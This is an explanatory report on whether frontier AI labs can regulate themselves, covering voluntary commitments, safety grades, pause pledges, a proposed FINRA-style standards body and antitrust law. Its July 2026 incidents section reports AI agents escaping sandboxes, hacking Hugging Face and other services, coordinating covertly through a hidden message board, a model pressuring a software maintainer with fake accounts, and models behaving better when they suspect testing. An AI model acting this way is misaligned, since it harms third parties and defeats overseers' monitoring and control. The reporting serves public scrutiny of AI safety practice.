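In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) applies this argument to Altman. She writes that nobody elected him to decide that the world should accept some harm in exchange for AI's benefits, and that most people would refuse the trade. She cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place.

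Companies sometimes answer that customers can hold them accountable by taking their money elsewhere, but people who aren't customers can't do that. A stronger answer is that an elected government may decide to leave safety to companies. Americans elected Trump, who signed the accord, and they can vote against his party if they dislike it. Austin objects that executives and officials are settling these questions in backroom meetings without political accountability, and Congress has not voted on the accord. People outside the United States have no vote on it, although the same models affect them.

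If public opinion set the rules, the executives who make the democratic argument might also face much stricter ones than they asked for. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and Altman has accepted pauses mainly as something labs should do when their own safety case is too weak. However, a poll is a poor substitute for a legislature, because respondents can support a pause without saying what they would give up for it.

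### A company should not judge its own work

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who later ran global affairs at Meta, says AI labs can't keep assessing their own work (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*).

Commercial pressure can distort a company's safety decisions even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose a safety team finds that a new model refuses to help make a pathogen in 97 out of 100 attempts, and the launch is next week. A manager who decides that 97 isn't enough will delay the launch and disappoint investors, while one who approves the model only has to find reasons why the three failures were unrealistic, and there usually are some. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues for a check that would orient these decisions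 toward the public interest.

The labs reply that they are already bringing in outsiders. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) points out that the AI companies, unlike banks, are choosing who examines them. The labs' claim that outsiders can't replace internal checks is stronger, because somebody who tests only the finished model may miss a problem that the company's engineers saw during training.

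### The case for leaving it to the companies

The companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and they can see all of their own training runs and unreleased systems. A regulator would have to hire people with the same skills on a government salary, then ask the companies to show them what to look at. If the regulator didn't know a kind of failure was possible, it might not ask about it.

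Companies can also change a test in an afternoon. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now produce most of the leading AI companies' software. Clegg, despite his doubts about the labs, calls the EU's AI Act a "dog's dinner" drafted before ChatGPT existed. A Lawfare commentary similarly criticizes many American bills for treating AI as a static, uniform technology, which means their definitions may not fit the models that exist by the time they apply.

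Governments may also use safety powers for other purposes. An official who can block a dangerous model can also block one that gives unwelcome answers, or punish a company whose chief executive has annoyed the president. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and in June the administration cut off foreign access to his company's newest models on security grounds. Whatever the merits of that order, a lab that has fallen out with a government has good reason to worry about giving that government a veto. A regulator's misuse of power is also harder to escape than a company's, because customers can move to a rival company but not to another regulator.

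The Trump administration mainly objects that global rules would slow useful work. Trump told the UN that he would not "stifle growth of anything that's going to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. A White House policy framework is meant to deliver innovation without new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

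Mistakes in global rules are harder to spot and fix than mistakes in national ones. When one country's rule is too strict, its neighbours can show that they did well without it. But if every country adopts the same bad rule, there is no country left to compare against, and dozens of governments have to agree to repeal it.

These are good arguments, especially those about speed and political abuse, but they count against some kinds of rules much more than others. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed to the Security Council a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would slow very little useful work. Geo News' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026) reports that Gates doesn't expect safeguards to hinder the industry dramatically either. The June order came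 from a government with no AI statute, so the lack of rules has not prevented political interference. If a law spelled out when the government may block a model, a company could cite it in court.

### Not companies alone, or not companies at all?

Most of the arguments for leaving safety rules to companies only support involving them. A lab's biologists are the right people to help write the questions for a pathogen test because they have expertise and access. But how much danger the public should accept is not a technical question, and those advantages don't make the lab the right body to decide it.

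The people quoted here disagree about who should decide when a lab and its examiners differ, but almost none of them want to exclude the companies. Lehane writes that "no company, industry, or government can meet this challenge alone". Bengio wants "true scientific independence from the companies", but would still have developers prepare the evidence that their systems are safe, then convince independent experts. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, all support independent testing and a US-led body, but differ over Washington's role in it.

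### Asking for rules to shut out rivals

When market leaders ask for regulation, their rivals tend to suspect regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve the companies they should restrain. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the blogger Rod Trent writes that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Critics can also point to Amodei's own essay, in which he writes that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

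Rules can protect leading firms in several ways. If an annual audit costs $50 million, a lab with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a challenger with revenue of $100 million spends 50%. A limit on how fast everyone may improve keeps the leader ahead, whereas a ceiling on capability, like the one Altman and Brockman suggested in November, lets rivals catch up while the leader waits. The forum Altman proposed in July could also protect leading firms, because whoever wrote its rules would have some control over who could buy the best models.

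OpenAI's main reply is that the duties should fall only on the few largest labs. Lehane would exempt startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier, and he doesn't want safety rules used to restrict open models. Altman told the Security Council that standards should not lock in incumbents. Amodei has also repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies, according to Lawfare. If only the largest labs have to pay for audits, everyone below the threshold gains an advantage over them.

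This addresses most of the worry about startups. It helps less when a company is about to catch up with the leaders, because the company would cross the threshold and face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. A threshold set a little too low would affect that company even earlier, so it matters whether the leading labs help to set it.

Another reply is that a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine. Bengio, who has no frontier lab to protect, wants licences and compulsory insurance, both stricter than anything in OpenAI's September plan.

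The suspicion also fits some of Altman's proposals better than others. In 2023 he asked the Senate for a licensing requirement, which is a classic way to keep competitors out. The standards OpenAI proposed in September 2026 require no licence or approval, so they could hardly exclude anyone. But companies can also capture a rule by keeping it weak, for instance by choosing easy tests or friendly evaluators. That is the greater danger with voluntary standards, and exempting small labs does nothing to prevent it.

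## How well have AI companies kept their own safety promises?

The case for leaving AI safety to the companies depends partly on whether they keep their promises. They have made formal promises since July 2023, when seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted eight voluntary commitments drawn up with the White House. Nine more signed later. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies went further by promising not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

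Several groups have since graded the companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies that signed the White House commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the Seoul signatories on whether they had written the risk policies they promised (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the newest of the three, grades safety practices in general as well as promises.

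| | White House promises | Seoul promises | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded by | Wang and colleagues | The Midas Project | Seven experts for the Future of Life Institute |
| Companies | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Evidence | Companies' public documents up to 31 December 2024 | Risk policies due by 10 February 2025 | Public material and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 |
| Best result | OpenAI, 83% | B- | Anthropic, C+ |
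| Worst result | Apple, 13% | F (six companies) | F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) |

### What the grades measure

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every item and initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, or about a quarter. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the wording. For example, it is hard to say when a company has finished "advancing privacy".

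The sixteen companies scored 53% on average for keeping their promises. They did best on promises that cost them little or helped them sell. All sixteen, for example, described what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. They averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and eleven scored zero. A thief who copied the weights could run the model.

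A zero means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for protecting weights, so a company can disclose something useful without helping anyone steal its weights.

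Some of the points were also easy to earn. Every company got one for joining a forum where companies share information, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI safety institute, but only seven could show that any forum they had joined shared information about risks. The study can't show whether the promises changed anything, since a company might have done the same things without signing.

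The Seoul grades mostly measure companies' written policies. The companies promised to hold back dangerous systems, and even a good policy is only a first step towards that. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Other signatories still had none.

For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, seven reviewers read the evidence on 37 indicators and graded each company in six areas. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that they disagreed widely. The institute also campaigns on AI risk (it organised the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause), and it may have chosen strict graders. That would affect the companies' scores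 more than their ranking. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). No company got more than a C- for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more powerful AI.

eWeek adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. OpenAI had the best grade for risk assessment, and within weeks of the index's publication its agents had broken into another company. The reviewers had at least seen part of the problem. They advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely, instead of afterwards.

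### The promise to stop

The most demanding promise a lab can make is to stop if its safeguards are not ready. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy set out capability levels and the protections each would need, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time.

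Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) quotes a company statement arguing that if Anthropic stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

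This is the same problem as in the two-lab game, where a careful lab gets nothing if its rival goes fast. It is a serious argument, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. The company says it had hoped the industry would agree on the risks by now, but the industry hasn't. So Anthropic made an unconditional promise while hoping it would never have to keep it alone. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no lab's safety commitments are worth anything.

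That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic announced the change openly and people already knew it could revise its own policy. But a policy that a company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient is closer to a statement of intent than a promise. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that some of the four companies had made theirs depend on what competitors do. In its 2025 safety framework, for example, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that companies began to weaken these voluntary promises before governments had a durable alternative.

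Anthropic has faced the sharpest criticism, perhaps because it had promised the most. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers include safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they probably agree more about Anthropic's credibility than about what it should do.

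Anthropic answers the charge of racing with essentially the same argument it made in February, that if the most careful lab drops out, less careful ones will lead. Nobody can test this claim without knowing how much Anthropic's presence changes its rivals' behaviour, and any lab that thinks itself the most careful could make the same argument.

### What people inside the companies say

Outsiders mostly see documents, so accounts from people who have worked on safety inside the labs are useful. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied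 that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

At least four other people with senior roles in safety or ethics had left OpenAI by August, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). They may not all have left in protest, because people leave fast-growing companies for many reasons. Those who stay may be happier with their employer than those who go. Evan Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, put the risk of extinction from AI above 10% within a decade but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter.

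One of the White House promises was to empower safety teams. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if its documents named such a team and showed that the team had either enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it. The index's reviewers later advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisory group.

### The incidents of July 2026

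A lab may also break a promise because it has lost track of what its models are doing. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had discovered only the day before that its own AI agents were the attackers.

OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. Thousands of agents found a way out of the sandbox, an isolated test environment, and hundreds of them took part in the attack, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI said the agents had picked out Hugging Face as a possible source of models and data that would help them complete the test, according to *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026).

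The agents also hacked four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had worked together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, but told Fortune that closely monitoring agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its riskiest work closely. It has since acknowledged dozens more incidents, including leaks of ChatGPT users' private images.

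In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test its models for hacking ability and for the risk that they would act on their own. It was testing its models' abilities when the agents got out, so it failed more from a lack of competence than from a lack of will. Stronger incentives alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI could not stop something it had not noticed.

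The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, had a similar problem the same month. During one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute disclosed in early August that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions online, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). It says no harm resulted.

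The model was Anthropic's, though Anthropic did not run this test, which had internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In its October assessment, the company called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute also replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but the model attacked no less often, according to the institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they think they are not.

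Outsiders were the first to report both July incidents. In September Transluce, an independent research group, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about it. OpenAI did better with an escape on 20 September, disclosing it within five days. But the public still depends heavily on victims and outside researchers to learn what happens inside the labs.

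### Pauses and delays

OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached that level. Eleven days later, it announced its first pause for safety reasons.

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its systems. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also set up new monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. If the monitors raise an alarm about a serious breach, staff are supposed to stop the work unless they can rule out the danger within 30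 minutes.

It is unclear how much OpenAI sacrificed by pausing. Some commenters quoted by 刘 suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and nobody outside OpenAI could check. The timing suggests that the company gave something up. Its operating loss had just grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter, and investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. But Altman said that the pause would affect more distant releases and that new models were still coming soon. Astra itself was on sale by early September.

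Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally in the past and would do so again, Stanciuc reported. Two days later the company disclosed the 20 September escape, in which an agent in another sandbox had reached a public chatbot, and said it had paused training again. This is good evidence that OpenAI will stop when something goes wrong, but also that the safeguards it announced in August were not enough. 李 reports in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* that the company now says it writes safety cases before major training runs, but outsiders will find this promise hard to check too.

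When a rival paused, Anthropic initially kept going and said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This response is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, but also with a lab believing that its safeguards were good enough.

By September Amodei was arguing for coordinated pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the second part of that essay, on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time for security and alignment work. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14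 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The delay should affect the whole field much less than it affects Anthropic, because it applies to one training run at one company, Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and competitors have not agreed to wait.

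The delay could still be useful. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing means labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let a model escape, the delay will have been very valuable. The problem is that Anthropic decides how much time is enough.

### Letting assessors in

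Both companies have begun to address this. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, the group that had raised the alarm about the cryptocurrency exchange. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

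These arrangements could fill one of the biggest gaps in the studies. If a company publishes nothing about how it protects its model weights, an assessor inside the lab can find out whether it is keeping its protections secret or neglecting them. Some redaction is reasonable, because a full report on a lab's security might help attackers. But the company has a say in what readers see, and the same paragraph can contain both dangerous and embarrassing findings. A delay in publication could also matter a great deal if it lasted until after a model's release.

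### OpenAI's record on binding rules

OpenAI has called for binding rules on AI, but for several years it often failed to support them when legislatures proposed them. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The next month, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the largest models, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

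In 2025 Brockman and Lehane helped found Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly from Brockman, to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 it had spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which Lehane lists among the laws OpenAI has supported. The fund was not OpenAI's, but it is hard to take OpenAI's support for the law entirely at face value when its president, Brockman, was helping to pay for a campaign against the law's sponsor.

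OpenAI has since become much more supportive of regulation. On 9 September 2026 Lehane endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and another on standards for AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement couldn't help them there, although the governor could still have vetoed them, as he did SB 1047. Brockman also withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI's own staff. That was probably the bigger concession, and it suggests that employees can hold a lab to its promises in ways that customers can't.

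### Promises under competition

AI companies have kept their promises to test and publish much better than their promises to stop. Competition explains much of this, because a lab may lose its lead by stopping but loses very little to its rivals by publishing a report. Yet the written pledges have poorly predicted what the labs would do. OpenAI paused twice after giving itself more room to proceed, and Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after deleting its promise to pause.

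However, both companies stopped only for weeks, and neither is known to have fallen far behind as a result. No frontier lab is yet known to have held back for a year while a competitor overtook it. The revisions since 2025 suggest that the labs don't expect to hold back that long if a competitor is overtaking them.

A promise to stop if others stop is more believable because it asks less of the company. But it works only if each lab can see what the others are doing, as in the repeated version of the two-lab game. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, tailored to each company, and publicly verifiable. The 2023 commitments did not require companies to show how they were complying. The September 2026 accord asks for auditors, but for now labs learn of a rival's pause mainly from the rival's own announcement.

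## Could the companies police themselves through a shared standards body?

A lab could more easily trust its rivals' promises if an organization they had all accepted could check them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body to do this on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The US government would oversee it, and AI companies would pay for most of it. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

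The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough on them would count as frontier, whether American or foreign, open or closed. At first, labs would voluntarily hand over these models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its guardrails. The labs would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a lab that knows the questions can train its model to pass.

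Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. His plan therefore starts as self-regulation but could come to resemble the licensing agency that Altman described to the Senate in 2023.

That may be why it appealed to people who disagree about regulation. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and that even David Sacks, who has generally opposed anything like a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation. Bengio was more critical and asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory testing, since Hassabis had said only that the change could follow quickly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that under Amodei's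 plan, by contrast, a federal agency could block releases from the start.

### How FINRA polices brokers

Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American stockbrokers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, and its members' fees pay for the work.

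FINRA gets its power from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public to join. If a brokerage sells unsuitable bonds to pensioners because the commissions are high, FINRA's examiners can visit the firm, demand its emails and trading records, and bring a case. A hearing panel can then fine the firm, bar the brokers responsible from the industry, or expel the firm. An expelled firm loses the right to do business with the public.

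The industry pays for FINRA and supplies much of its expertise, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

Even so, FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn reports that it labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year it had the power to apply that label to high-risk firms. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, used only public information and found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the two-lab game, such a penalty would be too small to make careful behaviour the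 better choice. FINRA has these problems despite compulsory membership and a federal supervisor, so an AI body with neither would probably have worse ones.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a shared AI standards body. They had begun discussing one before Amodei called for coordinated pacing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days after his call, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

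Almost everything else known about the plan comes from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. They said the body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no public sign of a launch by early December, so the later date looks more likely.

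The same people said the Standards Authority would support outside testing before a model's release and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It would turn the labs' existing voluntary promises into specific practices, which might clarify some of the vague wording that made the 2023 promises so hard to grade. It would also certify independent auditors. That could help with the White House accord, although the accord's 31 December deadline for hiring auditors will probably pass before the Standards Authority can certify any.

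The standards body's planners have not decided whether it should test models itself. CAISI already does, but some of the planners doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months, Kahn reported.

The three companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June, about becoming the body's chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Other names under discussion include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR. The planners had not contacted everyone on the list, so the list is weak evidence of who would run the body.

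### How it lost its federal overseer

The three companies originally wanted the government involved. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). In that version, the SEC would have overseen the AI body, as it oversees FINRA.

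李, again citing unnamed sources, reports that officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation. By this account, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. President Trump seemed content with this when he announced the accord on 29 September. "They're going to be policing each other," he told reporters, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

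In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that AI companies need independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves important questions open. Keeping an administration at a distance is valuable if it might use safety powers against companies it dislikes. But Gadinis's argument requires independence from both the government and the labs, and a body that three labs design and launch would be independent only of the government.

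The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with the Standards Authority as people close to it describe it.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public | Nobody at first; later, any developer that wants to deploy a frontier model in the US | Nobody; membership rules undecided |
| Who approves its rules | The SEC | Its own board, under federal oversight | No outside body |
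| Examinations | Can visit firms and demand records | Tests up to 30 days before release | Supports outside tests and certifies auditors; own tests undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions, bars and expulsion | At the later stage, no US deployment | None announced |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | Federal government | None |

The most important differences are in the rows on participation and penalties. FINRA can threaten to put a brokerage out of business, while a voluntary body can at most withdraw a lab's membership benefits, which at first might be little more than a good reputation. The threat of expulsion would not deter a lab that expected to gain more from a fast release than from remaining a member.

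A contract could make the threat bigger. For instance, each lab might deposit $2 billion with the Standards Authority and lose it for releasing a model that had failed the tests. This would be a serious penalty, and the labs could set it up without a statute. But rivals would then be fining each other for releasing products, which is the sort of arrangement antitrust law exists to prevent.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Appia Foundation

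The three companies already belong to a shared safety body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023 to advance safety research, identify good practices and support standardised testing, according to Newsio (2023). Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum also shares information with policymakers and within the industry, and has set up a $10 million AI Safety Fund, according to PulseAugur's *Frontier Model Forum names new director, launches $10M AI safety fund*. By comparison, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, spends more than $1 billion a year.

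The Forum gives its members somewhere to compare methods, which may be all they need if they are in the assurance game described earlier, but it does not inspect or punish them. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another body would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to respond to public worry. The Standards Authority could answer this doubt by publishing the result when one of its founders fails a test.

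The Appia Foundation has a more technical job. OpenAI helped found it, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, hosts it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria that outsiders can use to check a company's models, infrastructure and applications.

International standards are often too general for an auditor to apply directly. In a hypothetical example, a standard might require a company to control access to its most sensitive systems, and Appia's version could require a list of everyone who can copy the model's weights, a log of each time they did so, and proof that the company revoked access for people who had left. Auditors in Toronto and Seoul should then reach the same verdict, and a customer in Seoul could rely on the Toronto audit instead of paying for a second one.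 But Appia would not set a limit on how dangerous a model may be, or make any company submit to the checks.

Governments and charities have added other voluntary efforts since September. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute offers to help the industry develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it does not want to impose requirements. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the signatories to ten new principles for responsible AI, which the Ditchley Foundation drafted after King Charles III hosted a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland.

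### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

The Sherman Act of 1890, an American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason" and ask whether they harm competition more than they help it.

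Two labs that compare methods for a pathogen test would probably face little antitrust risk under the rule of reason. But if they agree that neither will release a better model before March, they are limiting what customers can buy, and a court might treat that as an output restriction. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists output restrictions among the main antitrust concerns about cooperation between labs, along with dividing up markets and sharing sensitive information.

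A safety motive may not protect the labs from antitrust law either. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because it amounted to saying that competition itself was bad. Labs that justified a joint slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

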